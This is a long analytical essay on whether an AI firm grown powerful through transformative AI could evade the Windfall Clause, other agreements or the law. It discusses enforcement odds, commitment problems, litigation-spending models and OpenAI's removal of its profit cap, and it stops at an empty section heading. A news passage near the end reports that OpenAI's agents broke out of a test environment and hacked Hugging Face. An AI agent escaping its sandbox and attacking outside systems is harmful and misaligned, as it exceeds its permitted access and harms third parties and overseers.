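# Could a firm with transformative AI escape the law and its own agreements?

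## The objection and what it claims

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several proposals for governing it depend on promises that AI firms would make while they are still ordinary businesses and would have to keep after they develop transformative AI. For example, a firm might promise to share its gains, or rivals might agree to slow down or to meet a common safety standard. Critics object that a firm with transformative AI might be too powerful for any court or government to hold it to its promises. The same worry applies to ordinary law, which also depends on enforcement.

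Suppose an AI firm signs a contract today promising a charitable fund a share of any enormous profits. In 2060 the firm earns $5 trillion in a single year, in a world economy of $268 trillion, and the fund sends it a bill for $488 billion. The people who signed the contract have retired. The firm can outspend the fund on lawyers many thousands of times over, and the government whose courts would hear the case may itself rely on the firm's systems. The firm would rather keep the money, and it is unclear who could make it pay.

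### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, works out the sums in that case. It proposes that AI firms voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become a large share of world output. The firm makes the promise to a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the general good. As the firm's counterparty, the distributor has a right to have the promise kept and can sue to enforce it. The paper sets the rough threshold for "windfall profits" at annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy).

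The firm pays a rate that rises in steps with its profit, as with income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The schedule below is an illustration, and its authors expect that better ones exist.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the band | Owed on a $5 trillion profit in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 on the first $268 billion |
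| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, since profits stop short of this band |

The total comes to $488.12 billion (in 2010 dollars), a little under a tenth of the year's profit. A firm that earned 10% of gross world product would owe about 18% of its profit, and because the top rate is 50%, no firm would owe as much as half. These are remote cases. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, Saudi Aramco was the only firm then in the 1% band or higher, and the authors found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% band.

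Two features of the design already address the risk that a firm will be reluctant to pay. The total owed rises smoothly with profit, so there is no single profit level at which evasion suddenly becomes worthwhile. The small payments due in the 1% band would also get the firm used to paying and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to bind itself.

The expected cost of making the promise is low. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion case by 2060 and owing the same sum every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost to that firm today is about $649 million. They compare this with the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which came to about $414 million in 2010 dollars, and conclude that the promise would cost only about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. But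 if the firm ever has to pay, the bill for one year will be about 750 times the $649 million estimate, and the people who receive it will judge it by its size at that time.

Whether the promise is legally valid is a separate question, and the authors are fairly confident that it is. They argue that American courts would treat the Clause as binding even if the firm got nothing in return, because those courts have traditionally favoured pledges to charity. The objection assumes they are right about this and concerns how far a valid contract could constrain such a firm.

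### How the proposal's own authors put it

O'Keefe and colleagues raise the objection themselves, under the heading "Rule of law might not hold if windfall profits are achieved". Any firm that owed large sums under the Clause would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and it might use its financial and technological advantages to resist enforcement. They fear it could defeat any legal challenge, get round the Clause through loopholes or other means, or bribe, threaten or otherwise manipulate lawmakers, judges, witnesses and police.

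In reply, they list some safeguards, such as choosing courts carefully and giving the distributor an ownership stake, and add that the payments would themselves slightly reduce the firm's power. They do not think this is enough to rule the danger out. They concede that the survival of the rule of law depends on factors far beyond one project, and that its possible failure under transformative AI is a broader concern than the Clause.

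This concession makes the objection harder to avoid, because governments may not be able to solve the problem by dropping the Clause and taxing the windfall instead. A firm that can defeat a distributor in court may also be able to defeat a tax authority, or to prevent the tax from becoming law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect states to get better compliance with a tax than a distributor would get with the Clause, because states have greater resources and powers. They also expect a tax proposed after the windfall has arrived to face a very well-funded opponent, which is one reason they want a promise in advance. They admit that the same opponent could later fight the enforcement of that promise.

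### Rule of law, enforceability and the enforcement chain

"Rule of law" has many definitions. Here it means that everyone, however powerful, is subject to public, general rules applied by independent courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces much of the modern idea to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and possible to follow, and that officials should follow the rules they have declared. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, held that a legal system can meet this standard and still contain bad laws, much as a sharp knife can serve a bad purpose.

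The objection most directly threatens Fuller's last requirement, that official conduct match the declared rules. If the rule is that debtors pay, officials violate this requirement when they let one debtor off because they fear it. But if the firm's lawyers find a real gap in the wording and an honest judge gives effect to it, all of Fuller's requirements are still met, even though the distributor gets nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues list loopholes and bribery together under a heading about the rule of law, but only bribery is a failure of the rule of law.

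Enforceability is the likelihood that legal process will make a firm perform a duty, or recover the duty's value, when the firm would rather not perform. Even in a country with excellent courts, a duty can have low enforceability because the contract is badly drafted or the breach is hard to detect.

Enforcement runs through three steps, and all of them must succeed. Somebody has to find the breach and prove it. A court has to rule against the firm. Then somebody has to carry the ruling out, by seizing assets, say, or by compelling an act; lawyers call this execution. These steps make up the enforcement chain, and as a rough model the chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

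P(chain holds) = P(breach proved) × P(adverse ruling, given proof) × P(ruling carried out, given the ruling)

If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, all three succeed about 73% of the time. If the firm can push any one of them down to 10%, the figure falls to about 8%. The firm can concentrate its effort on the weakest step, while its opponents have to defend all three. The model covers only contested cases. It leaves out settlements and firms that pay without a fight because they expect to lose, so it doesn't capture the whole value of having a contract.

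### Lawful victory, corruption and defiance

People who say that a powerful firm "could just get out of it" may have any of three quite different outcomes in mind.

The firm may escape its agreement without breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a signatory that books its windfall in a sister company that never signed. If the drafters forgot to cover affiliated companies, the firm might owe nothing, and a court that ruled this way would be applying the law correctly. Lawful and unlawful ways to avoid paying can look similar, though. A signatory might instead pay the windfall out to shareholders as dividends before the distributor collects, but the authors point out that this would be illegal, because a corporation may pay dividends only from what is left after its liabilities.

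Alternatively, the firm may corrupt or deceive the process by hiding profits, bribing a witness or threatening a judge. The hearing takes place and the judgment is in proper form, but it rests on false evidence or a coerced decision. To an outsider this can look exactly like a lawful victory, since both end with a judgment in the firm's favour or with no case at all. The two problems need largely different remedies, because better drafting can close a loophole but can't protect a judge from threats.

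Or the firm may lose and refuse to obey. The chain then breaks publicly, at the execution of the judgment. Open defiance also takes a different kind of strength from the other two. The firm has to beat the distributor to win a lawsuit, but to ignore the judgment it has to withstand the state, along with the banks, suppliers and employees whom the state can order to stop cooperating.

Evidence about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. In *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike (2020) cites the small tax bills of the big internet companies as a sign of what a firm would do to escape its promise. Those tax bills are an example of loophole-hunting, so they are little help in judging whether a firm could ignore a court order. Some cases are also hard to classify. A firm might openly persuade a legislature to cancel all contracts of a certain type. This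 would involve no bribery or disobedience, but the result would resemble what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as rule *by* law, in which the powerful use law as a tool and escape its constraint.

### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A firm with transformative AI will be far more powerful than those who would have to enforce its duties.
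2. The firm will gain by breaking at least some of those duties.
3. At least one route of escape will be open to it: winning or outlasting the case, influencing the people who decide it, hiding the breach, or refusing to obey.
4. Nothing that anyone arranges beforehand will close that route.
5. So agreements and laws that depend on enforcement will not bind the firm.

The first premise is vague, because "those who would have to enforce" covers a charitable fund, a court and a national government with an army. A firm could easily become more powerful than the fund and still be weaker than the government. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the Clause could protect a firm from a public backlash in which governments tax or expropriate its windfall. But a government that can expropriate the firm can presumably also collect a debt from it. In a footnote, they accept that predicting such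 a backlash is in tension with predicting that a firm could resist enforcement, and they say it is hard to predict whether the backlash or the firm's resistance would win. The first premise is therefore a forecast, and they were unsure of it. They do give one reason to think a firm could reach such a position unopposed, which is that American antitrust law, as they read it, does not forbid a monopoly acquired without anticompetitive conduct.

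A large bill is not enough to establish the second premise. In the worked case, the firm pays $488 billion and keeps about $4.5 trillion. The firm gains from breaching its agreement only if it saves more than it expects to lose through penalties, the loss of customers and staff, and reduced tolerance from governments.

The fourth premise is a much stronger claim than the third. The third needs only one of the four routes to be open, while the fourth is a negative claim about every contract term, institution and statute that anyone might devise before the firm becomes powerful. A defender of such agreements can answer the fourth premise without making escape impossible, because enforceability is a matter of likelihood. A safeguard that raises the chance of payment from 10% to 60% helps the distributor a great deal, even if it leaves the route partly open. This allows for a weaker version of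 the objection, on which power makes duties less reliable but does not void them. O’Keefe and colleagues hold a similar view, writing that the Clause *might* fail and that their safeguards could help.

The conclusion also applies only to duties that depend on enforcement. A firm might keep its word because its managers believe in the promise, or because the public would not forgive a breach; O'Keefe and colleagues say that part of the Clause's success depends on governmental and popular pressure. The firm might also find it hard to break the law if the agents that do its work are law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principals order them. The argument does not show that any of these constraints would fail, but it leaves open who would ensure, years in advance, that they were in place.

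The strength of the objection depends on the duty. Profit sharing is in some ways the easiest duty to enforce. The Clause sets the debt by a formula based on the firm's accounts and a published estimate of world output, a named counterparty has strong reason to sue, and a late payment still provides most of the benefit of one made on time.

Safety agreements between firms are more fragile. A firm that promises another not to train a certain kind of system, or to halt when a test goes badly, may break that promise inside its own data centres, where the other cannot see it. By the time the other firm, a competitor, learns of the breach, it may have fallen too far behind to matter. Damages would be a poor substitute for compliance, so before the harm was done, the injured firm would want specific performance, a court order to do what was promised.

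Ordinary public law, which includes tax, criminal law and the regulation of dangerous products, is enforced by the state, the strongest of these enforcers. A state can bind the firm without its consent, compel evidence and close loopholes in its rules, and it is the only enforcer here that commands police. For the objection to succeed against public law, the firm must be able to capture, deceive or resist a government, which is a far larger claim than that it could outlast a charity in court. But private agreements also depend on the state. The distributor's judgment and the rival's court order take effect only as far as public officials can and will carry them out, so a firm that had escaped public law would have escaped its contracts too.

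## Why a shift in power can undo an agreement

A firm can sign an agreement in good faith and still have good reason to break it years later. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because the party making it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The objection to binding AI firms is that they pose this problem, so it does not depend on anyone at those firms being dishonest today.

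### A rising power cannot promise restraint

The standard account comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting would. One of his answers is that both sides may see such a settlement and still be unable to agree on it, because one of them would have an incentive to break it.

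His model has two states, A and B, which divide something of value in each of an endless series of periods. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A is the rising state: its chance of winning a war is p₁ today and a higher figure, p₂, from the next period on. B can foresee that A will then demand as much as its new strength allows, which leaves B only just willing to accept. The most A can offer in compensation is the whole of today's prize. If that is too little, B does better to fight now, and this happens when

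δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of fighting, and δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one.

A would gladly promise to restrain itself later, since it does not want to be attacked while it is weak. But no authority above the two states can make A keep its word. Fearon stresses that neither side is deceived. Each fully understands the other's motives, which never change. For an AI firm, this means that the founders' sincerity offers little assurance unless the people running the firm when the promise must be kept share it.

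Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one mechanism explains several kinds of conflict that Fearon had treated separately. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount there is to divide minus the total the two sides could secure by force. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize and that both sides are patient. B then fights if the rise in A's chance of winning, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B fights if A's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points.

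In Powell's account, a weak party holds off a stronger one by promising it a stream of later payments, then reneges once it has become strong. An AI firm that signed a Windfall Clause to head off taxes or regulation would be in much the same position as the weak party. On this logic, a government that expects the firm to become the stronger party should use its leverage now, by taxing the firm or taking a share in it, and rely little on a promise of money later.

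The speed of the shift matters too. Powell also discusses a later model of Fearon's in which territory is a source of strength and small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. The two states never fight, and in every round the declining state is only just willing to concede a little more. If AI firms gain power gradually, there may never be a dramatic breach. The counterparty might instead agree to a series of tolerable revisions and end up with very little.

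These models fit rival governments better than they fit a firm. Fearon's states have no court above them, unlike people inside a well-ordered state, where the central government can punish anyone who turns to violence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the models to rival governments in the period before one state builds superintelligence. A firm, however, signs its contracts inside a state that can enforce them. The argument applies to a firm only if transformative AI would leave the state unable or unwilling to enforce those contracts, which is what the objection's first premise asserts.

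### Agreements with no outside enforcer

Even if courts did fail, some agreements would still hold. In a self-enforcing agreement, no outsider decides whether anyone has cheated or sets the damages. In the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party stops complying if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The injured side's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation (Telser 1987, a book chapter of the same title).

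Two AI firms might promise each other to halt dangerous training runs. If one cheats, the other can start training again, and the prospect of renewed competition may keep both from cheating. That threat no longer deters a firm once it is so far ahead that it doesn't mind the competition.

A Windfall Clause is weaker from the start. After signing, the distributor supplies nothing the firm needs, so it has nothing to withhold if the firm stops paying. Any pressure to pay has to come from a court or from customers, staff and governments that react to the breach.

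### The compliance condition

Both kinds of pressure fit into one inequality. A firm that cares only about money obeys if

C ≤ qS + R

C is the cost of performing the duty, and S is the sanction the firm suffers if enforcement succeeds. R is the loss of trade and trust that follows a breach, whether or not a court acts. q is the chance that all three links of the enforcement chain hold.

Suppose a firm owes $500 billion, roughly the bill in the 2060 example, and a court would order it to pay the debt plus another 20%, or $600 billion in all. Assume for now that nobody else would react, so R is zero.

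| Chance of success at each link | q | Expected sanction | Firm's expected gain from breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.729 | $437 billion | $63 billion |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.857 | $514 billion | −$14 billion |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.090 | $54 billion | $446 billion |

Breach still pays when each link is at 90% but not when each is at 95%, and the break-even point is about 94%. Small gains or losses in enforcement can therefore change the firm's decision. In the last row, the firm has weakened only one link, but the sanction would have to exceed $5.5 trillion to restore compliance, which is more than the firm's profit for the year.

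Deterrence in this example depends heavily on the surcharge. If the court could order only the original $500 billion, S would equal C, and breach would pay at any q below 1 unless R made up the difference. With each link at 90%, R would have to be about $136 billion.

R is harder to estimate than the other terms, partly because the debt is due every year. Suppose a breach costs the firm $50 billion a year in lost business for ever. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss has a present value of $500 billion, which is enough to deter the firm from missing a single $500 billion payment. But a firm that stops paying for good saves $500 billion every year, so paying is the better choice only if stopping would lose it at least that much business each year. Customers also cannot punish a breach they have not heard of, so a firm that conceals its breach protects itself from R as well as from the court.

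The condition treats the firm as a single calculating actor that is indifferent to risk. Real managers may fear prison or disgrace more than the average outcome would justify, which makes compliance more likely than the condition implies. But the shift in power makes compliance less likely. C rises with the firm's profits, q falls if the firm gains influence over courts and officials, and R falls if its customers have no other supplier.

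### Law as coordination

The last link, carrying out the ruling, depends on other people's obedience, because no ruler or judge is personally strong enough to coerce a whole country.

The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of limited government on this fact. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 2014, first published in 1997) models the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. An official who violates rights can stay in power when some citizens are angry, but not when enough of them act together. Citizens struggle to do so because their situations differ, and those differences are hard to settle without some central direction. Limits on power last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

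Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticised some theories for assuming that a strong enforcer already exists, and others for assuming that people simply prefer to obey whatever carries the name of law. Their own account makes neither assumption. In its basic model, one seller deals separately with two buyers and sometimes cheats one of them. Only a boycott by both buyers is strong enough to deter the seller, but each buyer loses something by boycotting, and neither cares what happens to the other.

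The buyers lack a shared view of what counts as cheating. A public institution can supply one by declaring which acts are wrongful, even if it has no police. Each buyer then joins the boycott even when the other was the victim, because staying out would signal that the scheme had collapsed, and the buyer wants the scheme to exist when it is the victim itself. This works only if the declared rules are general, stable, open and impersonal, since otherwise a buyer could not expect them to protect it later. Lon Fuller required similar qualities of law for other reasons.

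On this view, a judgment against an AI firm has some force even if bailiffs cannot enter its data centres. Banks, customers, suppliers and employees all learn from it at the same time that the firm is in the wrong, and that the others know it too. A vague contract weakens this effect as well as the legal claim, because people who disagree about whether there was a breach will not act on it together.

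Something similar can happen inside an organisation. Dragu and Polborn (2021) studied administrators whose superiors ask them to carry out policies that violate rights. Human rights law that everyone knows about can shape what each administrator expects the others to do, and so affect whether a government stays within legal limits. Their argument concerns governments, but a company that wants to defy a court also needs help from accountants, engineers and lawyers.

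A firm with transformative AI would need its employees much less. If AI agents do the accounts, write the code and run the operations, the firm can dispense with the people who might have refused. This is the largest change the technology makes to the theory, and it explains the interest in law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders as some employees might have.

Customers are harder to do without, since a firm can't make a profit of $5 trillion unless somebody buys what it sells. But a customer's leverage depends on having another supplier to turn to. If one customer in a hundred leaves, the firm loses about 1% of its revenue, while the customer, perhaps a hospital or a ministry, may lose the system it runs on. Each customer would then prefer to leave the boycott to others. AI firms now depend heavily on investors, but a firm that could fund its growth from profits would need them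 far less. Control over the physical things a firm needs, such as chips and electricity, is another source of leverage.

The firm would also need the legal system. Its windfall consists of bank balances, shares, patents and debts owed by customers, which have value only while courts and officials uphold them. If the firm defied the law entirely, it would put its own profits at risk. A clever firm would instead try to be excused from one expensive duty while the law still bound everyone else. Its success would depend on whether other people saw the exemption as a threat to them or as a dispute between a company and a charity.

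### Would one firm tower over everyone?

All of this assumes a firm far stronger than its opponents, and present firms are far from the position the Windfall Clause describes. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so 1% of it is more than $1 trillion. No AI developer or chip maker has reported an annual profit that large, and even the largest one's annual revenue is below $1 trillion. Much of what the public hears about private AI companies' finances also consists of unaudited "run rates", which scale a recent month or so of sales up to a year.

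The leading developers also rely on investors' money rather than their own profits. An August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) put AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it (about $183 billion) linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors who supply money on that scale can ask awkward questions about a court judgment.

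Reaching the threshold would take a lot of growth, but it is conceivable. A firm with Apple's 2018 share of world output, about 0.06%, would need to double that share about four times to reach 1%. If AI made one company grow very fast, those doublings could come quickly, and in Powell's analysis quick shifts in power are the dangerous ones.

Even a firm that reached the threshold would not dominate everyone else through income alone. In the 2060 example, its $5 trillion profit is a little under 2% of world output, which leaves over 98% for workers, other owners and governments. A government that collected a fifth of a $50 trillion economy would take in $10 trillion a year, twice the firm's profit.

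Paolo Bova made a similar point in a comment on Jan Leike's critique, which Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Bova expected that a world with windfalls this large would contain other actors of comparable size, and that states would be richer too, because AI that generated such profits would probably grow the whole economy. They could then help pay for enforcement. He was very uncertain about this, because some companies have already become much richer than some states, and a state profiting from AI might not bother to defend a charitable clause. O'Keefe agreed with the argument and cited it as part of why Leike's critique did not convince him.

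The argument that one firm could come to dominate AI rests on the economics of the industry. O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI could become a "natural global oligopoly", a market that tends towards one or a few firms if nobody intervenes. Developing a system costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so large firms have an advantage. A system that can apply what it learns from one task to another also gives a firm reason to run many lines of business. And if AI replaces labour, a larger share of each company's income goes to its owners rather than to wages.

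The same paper also gives reasons why a global monopoly might not form. If skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry instead. Systems that learn from less data, or privacy rules that restrict the use of data, could weaken the advantage of size. Economists were far from agreement, according to the paper.

The number of firms matters to enforcement as much as their size. When there are three close rivals, customers can leave a firm that defies a court, and the other firms have a strong incentive to attract them. With a single supplier, R may be close to zero. Income is a fair guide to how much a firm can spend on lawyers, but it is an imperfect measure of power. A firm might keep its most capable systems for its own use and become powerful well before this appeared in its accounts, or a government with twice its income might depend on it for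 defence. The reply that everyone will grow richer is therefore a good answer to the worry about legal budgets but a weaker answer to the worry about dependence.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has already made a promise about extreme profits and then changed it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019, needing far more capital than donors would give, it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In a simplified case, an investor who put in $1 billion and whose stake grew to $300 billion would keep $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $200 billion.

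OpenAI removed the cap before it mattered. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose, and gave its investors ordinary shares with no limit on their return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%, along with a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises enough. In an ordinary success, this may be worth at least as much to the Foundation as the old arrangement. But in a windfall, which the cap was meant for, the right to everything above the cap would probably have been worth much more than about a quarter of the shares.

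The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, both reviewed OpenAI's plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said that his office had investigated for a year and a half, first the original proposal and then a revised one. He said it had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that safety comes first and that OpenAI stays in California. Staying is a concession only if OpenAI could have left, so its ability to leave probably gave it some bargaining power.

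Critics doubt that the conditions changed much. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigning assessment published a year after the deal, objects that the boards of the Foundation and the company have almost the same members. The memorandum with California gave the Foundation a year to add one director who served only the nonprofit. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, making two such directors out of eleven. The critics read this as doing the bare minimum. The appointment is also an example of a powerful AI firm meeting a specific, easily checked obligation before its deadline.

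Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued to undo the restructuring. He also asked the court to move an estimated $134 billion from the for-profit arm to the nonprofit and to remove chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that Musk had long known about the talks on a commercial structure and was acting out of competitive frustration.

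On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the verdict form asked about the time limits first and their answers settled the case (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

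Musk announced an appeal, but the rest of the case has delayed it. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary that follows the case to 10 August, explains that antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remain undecided and that a losing party normally can't appeal until the whole case is finished. Musk had asked the judge for an early final judgment on the charity claims, but by that date she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and had sent the whole dispute to a mediator.

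On the evidence so far, ending the profit cap revised a promise before anything was due under it, and public officials bargained over the terms and let the change proceed. No court has found the change unlawful or ruled on the merits of the charity claims. This is therefore poor evidence that an AI firm can defeat or defy the law.

The OpenAI case is much better evidence of the commitment problem. OpenAI was rising fast, its old terms made it harder to raise money, and it renegotiated them long before it had anything like transformative AI. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess and had the most to lose, but its board also controlled the company and so could agree to give the excess up. An independent distributor under a Windfall Clause could refuse such a change. Leike feared that a firm would search for loopholes after the windfall arrived, but a firm that can get its promise amended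 beforehand doesn't need loopholes.

The attorneys general have continued to scrutinize the company since approving the deal. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena concerns an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

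The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem found at every major AI lab. No court has yet tested the allegations, but in this case a government's dependence on an AI firm's money did not stop it from suing. OpenAI is one of the two firms behind half of California's AI investment boom, which the Los Angeles Times notes had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

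## Winning or outlasting a court case

A firm that wins its lawsuit stops owing the money without bribing anyone or breaking the law. Jan Leike's critique of the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe posted, centres on the fear that enough wealth would guarantee such a win.

### A million to one

Leike imagines a signatory that earns $11 trillion in one year. He argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the Clause for that year alone, preferably without losing much credibility. The drafters must work long before then and on a far smaller budget, because the windfall may never come. Even if they had $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike calls this the "legal offense/defense ratio" and admits he made up the numbers.

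He then looks for real lawsuits with a comparable mismatch. In the tobacco litigation, a group of American states sued the big cigarette makers over the cost of treating long-time smokers. The companies settled for $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. For the states to have outspent the companies by a million to one, the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000 on their defense.

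The "McLibel" case comes closer. McDonald's sued two campaigners in 1990 over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One campaigner earned at most £65 a week in a bar, and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They got no legal aid, so they represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars. Leike puts the ratio of spending below a thousand to one, and on his figures it was probably nearer a hundred to one. The campaigners lost and had to pay £40,000, although the judge upheld some of their claims. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the imbalance had made the trial unfair.

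Leike doubts that any case has ever reached trial with one side much more than a thousand times richer than the other, because a party that much richer can usually keep the dispute out of court. He concludes that nobody has evidence that the legal system would hold up if one side were a million times richer.

His precedents compare what two litigants spent on the same case, but his ratio compares a drafting budget with a litigation budget, as if the distributor would have nothing to spend once the firm stopped paying. The $10 trillion is also too high, because winning saves the firm only what it would otherwise pay, which is less than $5.5 trillion at the 2020 proposal's top rate of 50%. But $5.5 trillion is still 550,000 times the drafting budget. A firm might also sensibly spend more than one year's bill on one decisive case, because a ruling that voided the Clause would free it from every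 later payment.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out a bigger difficulty to Leike, who records it in a footnote. The people who would receive the money have as strong a reason to spend trillions as the firm does, provided they can raise the funds. The tobacco case suggests how they might raise them. The states' legal bill was so large because their lawyers worked for incentive fees, so the states did not need the money up front. A law firm or investor offered 5% of a $488 billion claim stands to gain about $24 billion. But investors will back the distributor only if they expect a court to rule for it and the firm to pay. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest while people still trust the courts, and investors could stop funding claims if most people came to believe the firm was untouchable.

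Brad West, commenting on O'Keefe's post, argued that once a firm has examined all the evidence and hired excellent lawyers, more money helps very little, and the result depends on the judge, the fact-finders and the facts. Paolo Bova's point about other rich actors also applies here, since a wealthy state could help the distributor keep pace.

Leike's critique did not convince O'Keefe, who thought the worst case would be a Clause under which the firm owed money to a huge number of individuals, because they would struggle to organise a lawsuit. A single body that received all the money would have reason to bear the whole cost of pursuing it, and O'Keefe would also make the firm pay that body's legal fees. He still credited the critique with helping to inspire his work on law-following AI.

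### What money buys in a lawsuit

West and Leike disagree about how quickly the value of legal spending falls away. Economists have a standard way to express this. They treat a lawsuit as a contest in which each side buys a better chance of winning, using a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on "rent-seeking" (spending effort to capture a prize that already exists). Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, made success depend on the defendant's true fault, on each side's effort, and on how decisive effort is relative to fault. In a simple form:

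firm's odds of winning = merit odds × (firm's spending ÷ distributor's spending)^a

The merit odds are the firm's odds of winning when both sides spend the same. Suppose they are 1 to 9, so that the firm deserves to lose and would lose nine times in ten. The exponent *a* measures how much spending affects the odds. If *a* is 0, spending makes no difference. If *a* is 1, doubling the firm's spending relative to its opponent's doubles its odds.

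The table applies the formula to the $488 billion bill from the 2060 example. The last two columns assume that the distributor can spend only $10 million and that the firm keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected bill by less than a dollar.

| *a* | Rise in the firm's odds when it doubles its relative spending | Firm's chance at 1,000,000 to 1 | Firm's best spending against $10 million | Firm's chance at that spending |
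|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 31% | $7 billion | 18% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 64% | $22 billion | 34% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 99% | $30 billion | 86% |

So if the firm outspends the distributor a million to one, the same weak defence could fail more than two times in three or almost never, depending on *a*. But a firm trying to minimise its total costs would stop far short of that, at between 700 and 3,000 to one, because beyond that point extra lawyers cost more than they save. If one ruling would also settle every future year's payment, the stake is about eleven times as large (at a 10% discount rate). With *a* at 0.2, the firm would then spend about $270 billion and win 46% of the time.

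The formula also shows how much Ngo's reply matters. Each side does best by spending *a* × p × (1 − p) × V, where p is the firm's chance of winning and V is the sum at stake. If the distributor can raise money freely, both sides therefore spend the same amount and their spending cancels out. With *a* at 0.2, each spends about $9 billion and the firm's chance falls back to 10%. Hirshleifer and Osborne would call that outcome just, because the plaintiff's success then matches the defendant's fault. The distributor's access to funds matters most when *a* is high. When *a* is 0.5, that access cuts the firm's chance from 86% to 10%.

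One feature of the formula is hard to believe, which is that enough money always wins. However small *a* is, as long as it is above zero, a firm can push its chance as close to 100% as it likes. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that in real litigation even unlimited effort may not secure a win. In their model, only part of what each side argues is sound, and the opponent can turn the rest to its own use. The firm's chance is then

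(t × firm's spending + (1 − s) × distributor's spending) ÷ total spending

where t is the sound share of the firm's arguments and s is the sound share of the distributor's. If t is 0.6 and s is 0.9, the firm wins 35% of the time when spending is equal and never more than 60%, whatever it spends.

This is West's ceiling in mathematical form. But the model requires more than half of each side's arguments to be sound, so a firm that vastly outspends its opponent always has a better than even chance of winning. The model therefore can't represent a hopeless defence, which an unambiguous contract might leave the firm with. It would take evidence to tell which formula describes real courts, and with what value of *a*.

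### Do richer litigants win?

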